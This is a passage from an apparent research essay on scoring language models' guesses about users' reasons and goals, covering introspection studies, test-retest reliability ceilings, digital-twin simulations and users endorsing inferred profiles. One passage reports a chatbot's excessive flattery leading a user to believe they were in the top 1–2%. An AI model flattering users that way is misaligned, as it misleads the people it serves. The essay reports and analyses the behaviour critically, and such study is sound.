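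Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging what would be a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than by remembering what went on in their minds. The best evidence is a study by Nisbett and Bellows in which participants read a woman's application for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities, then said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the application, predicted each fact's effect from a short description of it.

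| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' predictions | Correlation of participants' reports with the facts' real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| How likeable she was | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Participants and outsiders agreed closely on everything, but participants were right only about intelligence, where the outsiders' predictions were just as accurate (.98). Nisbett and Wilson think participants were right about intelligence because everyone learns what ought to count as a sign of it, and people do roughly follow those rules.

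These correlations are less reliable than they look. Each one compares averages for only five facts, so a single odd result could change it a lot. Averaging also hides differences between participants. If the spilled coffee made some of them like the applicant more and others like the applicant less, and all of them knew how it had affected them, the averages would not show that they knew. Critics also objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the study found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

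Nisbett and Wilson say that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though the two researchers were poor at predicting which factors would matter. They also acknowledge that people in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Their experiments show that a confident explanation can miss an important cause, but we can't infer from them how often chatbot users' explanations do.

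### Reasons for choices nobody made

In the stocking study, no one could tell which individuals had been swayed by position. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals who gave reasons that couldn't be right. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to give them the other photograph instead.

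Participants caught 13% of the 354 switches immediately, and at most 26% when counting those they mentioned in an interview afterwards. The rest of the time, they accepted a face they had just turned down and usually explained why they preferred it. Raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, so those features could not have been their original reasons. But a few described the face they had picked, apparently without noticing that it was no longer in front of them.

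*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports similar results with jam and tea, where people detected no more than a third of the switches. But *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) reports that most people who heard a description of the experiment with faces were confident they would have noticed a switch.

This effect, known as choice blindness, may occur partly because participants are too polite to mention the switch. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), argue that many participants notice it and keep quiet. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen, and the computer later showed each of them the wrong photograph eight times. They reported 56% of the switches straight away. The researchers then told them about the switches and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a list.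 Counting both the immediate reports and these later picks, participants identified 92% of the switches, and they wrongly picked fewer than one unaffected pair each on average. Their pupils had also widened at switches they said nothing about.

Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a switch during the experiment. Nine of those ten later said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two switches, then justified choices they hadn't made.

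Grassi and colleagues' switches were easier to spot than Johansson and colleagues' card trick, because there were more of them and participants looked at each picture for five seconds before speaking. The 92% therefore doesn't show that Johansson's participants noticed nearly every switch. But it does make their failure to mention a switch weak evidence that they had forgotten what they chose. Whether they forgot or noticed and said nothing, they gave a fluent reason that had nothing to do with their choice, which is a problem for anyone who scores guesses against reports.

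### What people are in a position to report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defend verbal reports by asking what a person could have remembered. People can usually say what they are paying attention to, or were a moment ago, because it is still in short-term memory. When asked about something they never paid attention to, they have to work out an answer. Someone who ignored the position of the stockings has no memory of its effect. In some of the experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's review, participants were in effect asked why they behaved differently from a group they never met, which they could not have remembered either.

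People can be extremely accurate when they report what they are about to do. Ericsson and Simon cite a study by Dulany and O'Connell in which participants stated the rule they were using as they sorted cards into piles. They put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would in only 11 of 34,408 trials. Sorting cards is much simpler than asking for help with a letter, and the result doesn't show how participants came up with their rules. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have no access to their own intentions.

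Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know better than any observer what they are attending to, feeling and planning. They and their critics disagree mainly about causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the stocking study on the grounds that sceptics test people on the causes of a decision, then conclude that people can't observe the decision itself. Someone might correctly remember comparing the fabrics and settling on the last pair without knowing why it seemed best.

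Some philosophers also defend first-person authority, the view that a person's sincere word about their own mind deserves special weight. If you ask the tenant whether she intends to demand the deposit, she considers what to do rather than making a forecast from her past behaviour, and her answer helps to settle the matter. The model can only predict what she will decide. She therefore has the last word on what she now intends, but that doesn't make her an expert on what led her to intend it.

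How much to trust a user's report in these tests therefore depends on what it describes. Reports about the current task are the safest to trust. The tenant, for example, could hardly ask for a politer letter without being aware that she wants one.

A reason for sending a message can be either a purpose or a cause. A user who was thinking about a deposit when she typed can report that purpose, but she may have to guess how a suggestion on the screen affected her. She is therefore more likely to know the answer to "What were you hoping would happen?" than to "What made you do that?" Specific answers are also more convincing. Ericsson and Simon point out that people can say they used subgoals to solve a problem without remembering any, but if they name a particular subgoal that fits what they did, it is harder to explain how they could have done so without remembering it.

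Users are probably the best judges of whether a reply annoyed them. But in *The Unreliability of Naïve Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people make serious mistakes even about their current experience, including what it is like to feel an emotion. That is a good reason to distrust fine distinctions in users' reports, such as between annoyance and disappointment, but less of a reason to doubt a user who says that a reply was no help.

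People find it harder to identify the cause of a feeling than the feeling itself. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who acted either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version liked his accent, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Yet the second group said the accent had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made them find the accent irritating. Similarly, a chatbot user who complains that a reply was too long may have become annoyed by its length because its advice had already annoyed them.

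To report a lasting motive, such as a wish to avoid conflict, the tenant has to generalise about years of her own behaviour, and other people may do that better than she does. Vazire (2010) proposed in *Who Knows What About a Person* that people are the best judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to see from outside, such as neuroticism, while others are the best judges of traits that are very desirable or undesirable. In an account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that people's ratings of their own intelligence and looks were almost unrelated to reality. Those close to them gave flattering ratings, but still rated the more intelligent and attractive people higher.

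Some of the self-ratings were too high and others too low. In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire attributes such errors to strong motives that can distort a person's self-image in many directions. We might therefore believe the tenant when she says she is a worrier, but ask her sister whether she is considerate. Still, Vazire and Carlson describe people's views of their own personalities as largely accurate.

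Psychological needs are the furthest from what users have in mind while they type. Few people asking about a phone charger are thinking about their need for security or autonomy. To report such a need, they have to interpret their own behaviour using a theory, which the brochure provided in Zhu and colleagues' study.

### When the guess and the report are both wrong

A guess can be true or false of the user, and it can match the user's report or not. All four combinations could occur with the tenant's letter:

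| | The guess matches her report | The guess doesn't match her report |
|---|---|---|
| True of the tenant | She wants her deposit back and says so, and the model guesses it | Her blunt first draft embarrassed her, but she leaves this out, and the model guesses it |
| False of the tenant | She says she asked for politeness to protect her deposit, and the model guesses the same, but she asked because of the suggestion on the screen | The model guesses that she hopes to renew the lease, which she neither wants nor mentions |

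Researchers want to know whether a guess is true (the row), but comparing it with the user's report shows only whether the two match (the column). Zhu and colleagues warn about the top right cell, where an insightful guess counts as wrong. They suggest also having users judge the guesses. That wouldn't expose the error in the bottom left cell, where a false guess counts as right, because the tenant herself finds the false explanation convincing.

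Language models are especially likely to share a user's false explanation. They learn from an enormous amount of text in which people explain what they and others do. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people draw on the same common stock of explanations when they describe their own reasons. In the job applicant study, outsiders came close to participants' reports even on the three judgements where the reports were wrong. A model that matches the tenant's report may similarly have learned what people say about requests like hers. Their agreement isn't evidence that either of them has found the cause. (It isn't evidence against it either, since participants and outsiders also agreed about intelligence, where both were right.)

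Matching false explanations can make a worse model look better. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 20 give plausible but false explanations. Two models both guess correctly for the same 40 of the other 80 users, matching their reports, and both miss the remaining 40. For the 20, the first model gives the same false explanations as the users, while the second finds the real cause in ten cases and gives the users' false explanation in the other ten. The second model is right about more users (50 against 40) but matches fewer reports (50 against 60). Training a model to match reports would push it towards the first model's behaviour.

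The mismatched-user baseline removes some of this advantage, but an explanation based on the details of the tenant's letter would still seem specific to her. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people's explanations to become more stereotyped over time. If they were right, a researcher who waits a week to ask may get reports that are less accurate and easier for a model to match.

### Reports that change because someone asks for them

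Asking for a report can change what a user thinks. Ericsson and Simon concluded that putting thoughts into words changes them only when the instructions call for something people wouldn't otherwise attend to. If so, a user who writes down "too long" as the thought occurs to them should go on thinking much as before. But Jin and colleagues asked users where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied. A user who is only vaguely unhappy with a reply has to look for a fault to answer that, and may find one they wouldn't otherwise have noticed.

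Someone who has just written that an answer was too long is probably more likely to ask for a shorter one. Users' notes may therefore have helped models predict their next messages both by revealing what some users were already going to do and by giving others the idea.

Researchers could measure how writing notes affects users' messages by asking a random half of users for notes and comparing the two groups. Jin and colleagues collected notes from everyone. The conversations in their study had a median of eight messages and replies, compared with two in each of two large collections of ordinary chats. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the notes, because a timed study differs from ordinary use in other ways too.

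### Tact and concealment

Sometimes users know why they asked but prefer not to say. The tenant might want a friendly letter because she keeps a cat against the rules and doesn't want the landlord to come round. If she tells the researcher only about the deposit, a model that guesses she is hiding something gets no credit.

Jin and colleagues promised participants anonymity, which should have encouraged frankness, but participants still knew that researchers would read what they wrote. Typing may also make people more guarded. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Silveira in which people taking a creativity test gave noticeably different answers in writing than aloud, apparently because they evaluated and censored their ideas as they wrote. Asking a small group of users to think aloud would show whether users censor much from their typed notes in the same way.

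Tact can also lead people to report things that aren't true. Grassi and colleagues' silent participants gave reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen because they thought the experiment required it. A paid participant might likewise write a few words of approval about a mediocre reply, which would make users seem easier to please than they are.

Concealment is easier to deal with than ignorance because the user knows the answer. Researchers can offer "I'd rather not say" as an option and leave those reports out of the score. They might not want to reward correct guesses about what users conceal anyway, since the tenant may never use an assistant again if it mentions the cat.

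### Goals that form during the conversation

A user may also have no definite goal to report yet. Suppose the tenant pastes in her letter with only a feeling that it sounds wrong. The chatbot's version gives the landlord a deadline for replying, and she realises that she wants a written record in case the dispute goes to court. Before she saw that version, a guess that she wanted one would have been neither quite true nor quite false, so the table of true and false guesses has no row for it.

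Jin and colleagues think that users' intentions often develop in this way over a long conversation. They classified 57.0% of users' messages as extending or building on an earlier task, 12.5% as completely new requests and only 2.9% as attempts to get a better answer to the same request. These figures fit the idea but don't establish it, because someone who asks for an itinerary and then for restaurants may have wanted both from the start. The users' notes would be better evidence because each has its own timestamp, so researchers could check whether a goal reported late in a conversation contradicts the earlier ones or adds to them.

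Asking users everything at the end would hide such changes. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which participants wrote essays against their own opinions and came to agree more with what they had written. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these participants said their opinion had been the same all along. People who hadn't been through this procedure remembered their earlier opinions easily.

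If the tenant does the same, she will say afterwards that she always wanted a written record. A model that guessed her goal from the first message would then be penalized for missing a goal she didn't yet have, while a model that had read the whole conversation could easily match her report. ThoughtTrace largely avoids this problem because users wrote their notes as they chatted. But Jin and colleagues also asked them after each task what they had expected from the AI, and by then the conversation may have changed their answer.

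A guess should be compared with a report from the same point in the conversation, and users should be able to answer that they don't yet know what they want. Some will decide while answering, so their report will be a better guide to what they want from then on than to why they sent their last message. An assistant might help an undecided user more by offering two different drafts than by guessing, but a test that scores only guesses gives no credit for that.

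## How consistent users' reports are, and the ceiling this sets

An undecided user may give one reason for a request today and a different one tomorrow, and a single guess can't match both. To find out how often this happens, researchers can ask each user the same question twice. The agreement between the two answers is the user's self-consistency. When the answers are ratings, psychologists use the term "test-retest reliability" for the correlation between the first and second ratings across users.

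Suppose users rate from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to learn how their spreadsheet works. One user's answers would average 5, but she answers 4 one day and 6 the next. A model that guesses 5 is a point off both times, even though 5 is the best guess. Random variation like this in the reports pulls their correlation with the guesses towards zero. Recruiting more users makes the estimate of that correlation more precise but doesn't raise it.

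### The correction for attenuation

Psychologists call this lowering of a correlation attenuation, and they correct for it with a formula that goes back to Charles Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of reports × reliability of guesses)

The formula assumes that each report is the user's true rating plus a random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in reports that comes from real differences between users.

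Say the users' first and second ratings correlate at .64, and the model always gives the same guess about the same user, so that its reliability is 1. If guesses and reports correlate at .48, then

.48 = true correlation × √(.64 × 1) = true correlation × .80

and the true correlation is .60. A model that knew every user's true rating would score .80, which is the ceiling in this example. The ceiling is higher than .64 because a second report contains fresh random error and a perfect guess contains none. A researcher who divided .48 by .64 would get .75 and overrate the model.

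Correcting a score also magnifies its uncertainty. With 100 users, the 95% confidence interval around .48 runs from about .31 to .62. After the correction, it runs from .39 to .77, even if we take the reliability of .64 as exactly right. When reports are very unreliable, the corrected score can be impossible. At a reliability of .20, an observed .48 becomes 1.07.

### Simulating a thousand people

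*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to judge models against people's own consistency. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life and views. GPT-4o read each transcript and predicted how that person would answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. The participants answered the questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

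GPT-4o picked the participant's first answer 68.85% of the time, and participants repeated their first answer 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided each simulation's accuracy by the participant's consistency and called the result normalised accuracy. It averaged .85, compared with .71 for simulations given only a few demographic facts about the person.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues dropped 27 questions that the interview had largely covered, such as whether the person was married. On the other 150, participants gave the same answer when asked again 79.5% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy was 65.6% (.83 after normalising). Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, reached 69.4% (.88) from the interviews alone and 72.8% (.92) when it also had the person's answers to the rest of the survey.

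Normalising is useful for comparing groups of people. Given interviews and survey answers, Opus 5.5 was 5.2 points more accurate for the political group it predicted best than for the one it predicted worst. Participants' own consistency also differed by 5.2 points between political groups, so the gap in accuracy isn't necessarily a bias in the model. Any guesser would do worse with people whose answers are less consistent.

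Normalised accuracy is less useful as a measure of how close a model comes to the best possible score. Suppose a user answers a question at random, saying "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise. Two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (.8² + .2²), but a model that always guesses "yes" will be right 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.18. In practice, GPT-4o's normalised accuracy was 1.05 on one survey question about people's jobs. Park and colleagues note that Spearman's correction doesn't apply to accuracy, and in the revision they add corrected correlations for the questions that allow them.

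### How normalising flatters the average guess

Dividing by self-consistency also doesn't remove the credit a model gets for knowing people in general. Park and colleagues' revision contains the figures needed to see how large that credit is. For 132 of the questions, they calculated how often giving every participant the most common answer in the sample would be correct. The last two columns below are calculated from their averages.

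| Source of the guesses | Accuracy | Divided by participants' consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 57.2% | .73 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5, demographic facts | 58.6% | .74 | .06 |
| Opus 5.5, interview | 68.2% | .87 | .51 |
| Opus 5.5, interview and survey answers | 71.8% | .91 | .68 |
| Participants two weeks later | 78.8% | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows how much of the gap each method closes between always guessing the most common answer and matching participants' own consistency. The demographic facts closed almost none of it, although a score of .74 sounds respectable. The interviews helped a great deal, but they closed only about half of the gap.

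Studies of digital twins give a less favourable picture. A digital twin here is a language model that receives a description of a real person and answers questions as that person would. Many of these studies use Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions and then, typically about four weeks later, answered 88 of them again. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) report in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that people's second answers scored 81.63 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The twins scored 72.65, or 89% of the people's score. But predicting each person's answers from the average of everyone else's scored 75.56, or 93%.

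Ahn and colleagues then subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving only differences between people. They estimated that 61.2% of this remaining variation was stable from one occasion to the next and 38.8% was noise. The highest correlation any guesser could expect is therefore about .78, the square root of .612. The twins' answers correlated with people's at about .23, and so accounted for only 5.28% of the variation. Correcting for people's inconsistency would raise the correlation only to about .29.

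People's inconsistency therefore explains very little of the twins' failure. Some of the missing information was in the records the twins were given. A simple statistical model using those records accounted for 15.35% of the variation, though it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same question.

The twins did much better on ten questions about people's support for various policies than on the rest, probably because the records contained more about related opinions. Park and colleagues' simulations may have done better for the same reason, since some were given survey answers that included the person's views on closely related issues.

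In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins predicted people's answers in 19 new studies. Ahn and colleagues report that the correlation across people averaged about .20 per question. Participants answered only once, so the ceiling is unknown. If their answers were as reliable as those in Twin-2K-500, the correlation corrected for unreliability would be about .25.

The self-consistency figure can be inflated by what people have in common. Park and colleagues' participants also played five games twice, two weeks apart, in which they decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. Each participant's two sets of five choices correlated at .90 on average. But nearly everyone hands over more in some games than in others, which is enough to produce a high correlation. When Park and colleagues tested within each game whether the more generous players were still the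 more generous ones two weeks later, the correlation averaged .44. The interview simulations' correlations with participants fell from .48 to .11 when computed within each game. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) treats these two kinds of correlation as separate measures, and other studies would do well to do the same.

### When the model is more consistent than the user

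Spearman's formula also includes the reliability of the guesses, since a model may answer differently when run again. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a test in which language models answered a survey 20 times as the same 30 made-up respondents. Reliability ranged from .52 to .93, and 23 of 31 models matched or exceeded .78, a published figure for people.

A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a study that repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with people and with AI-generated respondents. The AI samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing people's.

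Whether to correct for the model's inconsistency depends on what the researcher wants to know. On survey questions with ordered answers, GPT-4o's guesses from interviews correlated with the answers of Park and colleagues' participants at .51, and Opus 5.5's at .57. After correction for inconsistency in both the participants' answers and the models' guesses, the figures were .65 and .66. Opus 5.5's lead almost vanished because the correction raises a less consistent model's figure more, and GPT-4o gave the same answer in two runs on only 79% of questions, compared with 96% for Opus 5.5. The corrected figures may be a fair estimate of how well each model would do if many of its guesses were averaged. But a user who asks an assistant for help with a letter gets only one guess, so for comparing assistants it makes more sense to correct only for the users' inconsistency.

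### Errors that repeat and goals that change

The correction removes only random error. If our tenant gives the same mistaken explanation on both occasions, her report counts as perfectly reliable. If other users' reports are less reliable than hers, the correction will even increase the credit a model gets for sharing her mistake.

Real changes of mind cause the opposite problem. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park and colleagues' participants did the tasks twice "because people's preferences often change". But if someone changes their mind between the two occasions, both answers may be accurate. In that case, a model that missed the first answer was wrong, but dividing by the person's low consistency still raises its score.

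With three reports, a researcher can separate change from error. Random error lowers the correlation between any two reports by the same amount, however far apart they are, while real change lowers it more as time passes. Suppose users report three times, a week apart. Neighbouring reports correlate at .56, and the first and third correlate at .49. If the errors are independent and equally large each time, and change proceeds at a steady rate, then

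reliability = (.56 × .56) / .49 = .64

A researcher with only the first two reports would have used .56 as the reliability and corrected an observed correlation of .48 to .64 instead of .60.

Park and colleagues checked for real change by comparing their two-week correlations with reliabilities that Hout and Hastings had estimated from three waves of the General Social Survey, two years apart. Across 131 shared questions, the correlations averaged .81 and the reliabilities .73. Real change would have lowered the correlations below the reliabilities, so there was probably little of it. The correlations may be too high because some participants remembered their first answers.

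Opinions on abortion or public spending are among the more stable things to ask people about. A user's goal in a chat may last only ten minutes, and a tenant who wanted help getting her deposit back may have it two weeks later.

### A thought happens only once

Passing thoughts are an even harder case. If a researcher asks the tenant next week what she was thinking when she pasted in her letter, she can only try to remember the thought or what she wrote about it. If she repeats her first report word for word, that may show only that she remembers what she wrote. If she writes something different, she may have forgotten a thought that she reported accurately at the time. Low agreement would then suggest a low ceiling for guesses about the first report, when the ceiling might be high.

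The users in ThoughtTrace reported each thought only once, so nobody knows how consistent their reports are. The models averaged 2.93 out of 5 for guessing users' reasons, and nobody therefore knows how much higher they could have scored.

### Asking users about their goals twice

A study of user goals could ask for the second report within the same session, after a few minutes of an unrelated task, so that the goal is less likely to have changed. Researchers should show the user the conversation only up to the message in question, so that later replies don't supply a new explanation. A short delay also avoids losing people. Park and colleagues' recruitment firm invited 1,458 participants back after two weeks, and 1,052 completed the second round. Those who didn't complete it were about four points harder to predict, so a ceiling based on people who return may be too high for users in general.

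After a short delay, users can remember their first answer and repeat it. Researchers can make this harder by rewording the question, for example by first asking "What were you hoping would happen?" and later "What would have made the reply a success for you?" But some users will take these as different questions, which lowers agreement even when the users are consistent. Giving a random half of users the original wording again would show how much the rewording changes agreement.

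Spearman's formula can't be used when users answer in their own words, because there is no correlation to put into it. But the judge that scores the guesses can also score each user's second report against the first, on the same scale from 1 to 5. Any trouble the judge has recognising paraphrases will then affect both scores. Suppose second reports average 3.9, the models' guesses 2.93 and the mismatched-user baseline 2.7. The guesses' average is 75% of the second reports' average, but it covers only about a fifth of the distance from the baseline to that average.

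An ideal guess could score above 3.9, since it could leave out the random part of a second report. The 3.9 could also be too high a ceiling, because users tend to reuse their own phrases and a judge may reward that. Even so, collecting second reports from a few hundred users would show whether a score like 2.93 is low mainly because the models guess badly or because users describe the same goal differently each time.

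## Asking users to judge the guess instead

Suppose our tenant reports that she wants her deposit back, and the model guesses that her blunt first draft embarrassed her. The guess doesn't match her report, so it counts as a miss. But if the researcher shows her the guess, she may say that it's true and that she hadn't thought to mention it. Endorsement means that a user reads a guess and rates it as accurate. It can credit a model with insights that users left out of their reports or had never put into words, and nobody has to decide whether the guess and the report mean the same thing.

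Two systems describe people based on what they do on their computers, and researchers have tested both by asking users whether they agree with the descriptions. Both systems produce statements about habits and motives that few users would think to report.

### General User Models

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that observes a person's activity and writes statements about them, each with a confidence score. A language model proposes statements that an email or a screenshot might support. The software then looks up earlier statements on the same subject, and the model revises them using the new evidence. For example, the software had recorded that one of the researchers looked at ice cream recipes while writing. When he sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the model revised the statement to say that ice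 cream recipes regularly distracted him, and raised the confidence score from 6 to 10 out of 10.

In the first study, 18 people, most from one academic institution, gave the software their last 200 emails. Each then judged 30 statements about themselves, ten from the full system and twenty from two simplified versions. They accepted 76% of the full system's statements, including all of those with the highest confidence. In the second study, the software monitored the screens of five people for five days. All five knew the researchers or knew someone who did. They accepted 79% of the statements they judged.

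Shaikh and colleagues also report that the confidence scores were well calibrated, meaning that statements with a confidence of 70% should be true about 70% of the time. They measured this with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the user accepted the statement and 0 if not, and lower scores are better. On emails, the system scored .17, slightly better than the score of about .18 from giving every statement a confidence of .76. On screens, it scored .28, worse than the .25 from giving every statement a confidence of .50. Most of the error came from confidence that was too low. The confidence values may still have ranked statements usefully, but they were poor estimates of how likely a statement was to be true.

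Obvious statements can also easily get a high acceptance rate, as Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge. The two simplified versions did almost as well as the full system, at 73% and 74%, although participants preferred the full system's statements in direct comparisons. One participant responded to some factual statements about themselves with "What's so special about this?" Others liked the descriptions, and participants more than once compared the system to a BuzzFeed personality test.

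### Behavior Latticing

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer people's motives rather than only obvious facts about them. Their method has a model look for behaviours that recur or seem to conflict, then infer what might explain them. It does this separately for each day, then looks for patterns across days. For one participant, General User Models had inferred that she was applying to PhD programmes, whereas Behavior Latticing inferred that she took charge when helping others but avoided decisions about her own career.

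Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and rated statements from both systems on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). They rated whether each statement was accurate and whether it revealed "something important about who I am, not just what I do". These are the averages from 174 ratings:

| Question | Behavior Latticing | General User Models | p-value of the difference |
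|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.30 | 1.72 | .08 |
| Depth | 1.17 | −0.37 | below .001 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their statements are deeper without being less accurate. The difference in depth is large, but a p-value of .08 for the difference in accuracy doesn't show that the two systems are equally accurate. A rough calculation from the published test suggests the loss of accuracy could be anywhere from zero to about 0.9 points.

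In a second study with 12 other people, one participant described their view of themselves as blurry and said that reading the statements was "like looking at a mirror and finally understanding". Another read that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and wondered, "Do I have a problem?" He decided that the two did compete but disagreed that this was bad for him.

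The first participant may have recognised something true that they had never managed to express, which is what endorsement is supposed to credit. But they may also have adopted a clear description because they had none of their own, and their rating would be the same either way. The man who cooked would have struggled to give a single rating, since he accepted the observation but rejected the judgement that came with it.

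The second study also gives some evidence that the statements were useful. An AI agent proposed ways to help participants with their tasks, guided either by these statements or only by facts about the task. Participants rated the proposals guided by the statements higher for addressing their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7), and rated both kinds equally useful for the immediate task. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test proposals guided by statements about someone else. One proposal was to divide a report into small steps with scheduled breaks, which might have suited most of the other participants too.

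### Descriptions that fit nearly everyone

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes giving 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were all identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements in them from a newsstand astrology book. The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch described them, and the average was 4.26.

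All but one of the students accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", and on average they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements, or 78%. That is about the same as the acceptance rates for General User Models. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of that system's statements were specific enough to be false of most people, such as one that a participant did research related to civil engineering. But we can't tell from an acceptance rate of 76% how many of the statements were that specific.

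Forer argued that a client's agreement counts as evidence only if the descriptions distinguish one client from another. He also thought people were more easily misled when judging a whole sketch than when judging its statements one by one. One student accepted only five statements but still gave a rating of 4 out of 5 to the test that had supposedly produced them.

Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, after the circus owner who liked to have something for everybody. Dickson and Kelly (1985) review the later research in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* and object to calling people gullible for accepting such statements, since many are true of them. People are often good at spotting false statements that are specific. In the email study, for example, one participant rejected a statement that General User Models had based on a phishing email.

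Some statements fit nearly everyone because they describe both sides of a person, such as being generally cheerful but sometimes depressed. Behavior Latticing may be prone to producing such statements because it looks for behaviours that conflict. Many PhD applicants take charge when helping others and put off decisions about their own careers. The statement that this applicant does both may still have been a good inference from her behaviour, but her agreement is weak evidence of that.

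Asking users whether a statement sets them apart helps only partly. In a study by Harris and Greene that Dickson and Kelly describe, people rated a generic profile as more accurate but less individual than a genuine one based on their own test results. They also rated a deliberately false profile as more individual than the generic one, so a description can seem individual without being right. In several other studies, people rated a generic description as more accurate if the researchers said it was written specifically for them. A chatbot that begins with "Based on our conversations" may get higher ratings for the same reason.

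### Agreement and flattery

People may also accept statements that don't fit them, because agreeing is easy or because they assume the system knows best. If users accepted every true statement and half of the false ones, a system could get 76% acceptance when only 52% of its statements were true. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a participant with little knowledge of AI said of a chatbot's excessive flattery that they would assume, without any specific evidence, that the AI was right and they really were in the top 1–2%.

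In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people play an investment game and then read made-up predictions about their investing, supposedly from AI, astrology or a personality test. For the reference group in the statistical analysis, favourable AI predictions scored 5.10 out of 7 for validity. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower, a bigger difference than the 0.66 between AI and astrology. The researchers assigned the predictions at random, so their favourability was no guide to their accuracy. Some of the 1.19-point difference could still be reasonable, if people who had done well in the game had grounds to doubt an unfavourable prediction.

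Users may also hesitate to mark a true inference as accurate if they didn't want the system to know it. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The users mostly reacted with curiosity, but most of them found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it was wrong or because it was right and they didn't want the system to know it. Shaikh and colleagues let participants skip statements that invaded their privacy, which at least keeps reluctance to confirm such statements from counting as an error.

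Even honest ratings may not distinguish a better description from a worse one. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) gave 33 people two sets of scores on five personality traits, one from a standard questionnaire and one from 20 short conversations with a language model. Across participants, the two sets correlated at only .38 to .58, depending on the trait. Yet participants rated both sets about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, on average, on every trait. Both sets may have been partly right, but where they differed substantially, at least one must have been fairly inaccurate. The study didn't ask participants to rate someone else's scores, so it doesn't show how highly they would have rated a wrong set.

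### When the guess changes the user's mind

Users also endorse a guess only after reading it, and reading it may have influenced what they believe. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat interface that lists a user's goals and shows whether each reply confirms, contradicts or ignores them, with an explanation and highlighted examples. Twenty people used a chatbot to write an article for two imaginary bosses who wanted different things, such as formal and informal language. Half had the full interface, and the other half saw the list of goals but not the system's assessments of the replies.

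The explanations often led people to reconsider or revise their goals to fit the model's interpretation. Some also changed their answer on whether a reply met a goal from "no" to "yes" after seeing the system's evidence. People who could see the system's verdicts agreed with them more, which Coscia and colleagues attribute to having the verdicts on the screen. These people still rated the accuracy of this part of the system at only 2.9 out of 5.

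Some of these changes were probably improvements, since the highlighted examples showed people text they had missed. The study is also only indirect evidence about guesses, because the researchers supplied the six main goals and the verdicts were about articles rather than people's minds. But if seeing a verdict can change someone's view of a text they can reread, a plausible guess could change the tenant's view of a thought she had ten minutes ago.

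A researcher can measure such changes by asking for the user's report first. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had 20 employees of one organisation rate their own communication style on 92 items. The employees then saw a language model's scores for them, based on 90 days of their meeting transcripts and messages, along with the evidence for each score. In 411 reviews of particular traits, they adopted the model's score 31 times and settled on a compromise 42 times, so they changed their minds in about 18% of reviews. They rejected the model's score and kept their own 142 times.

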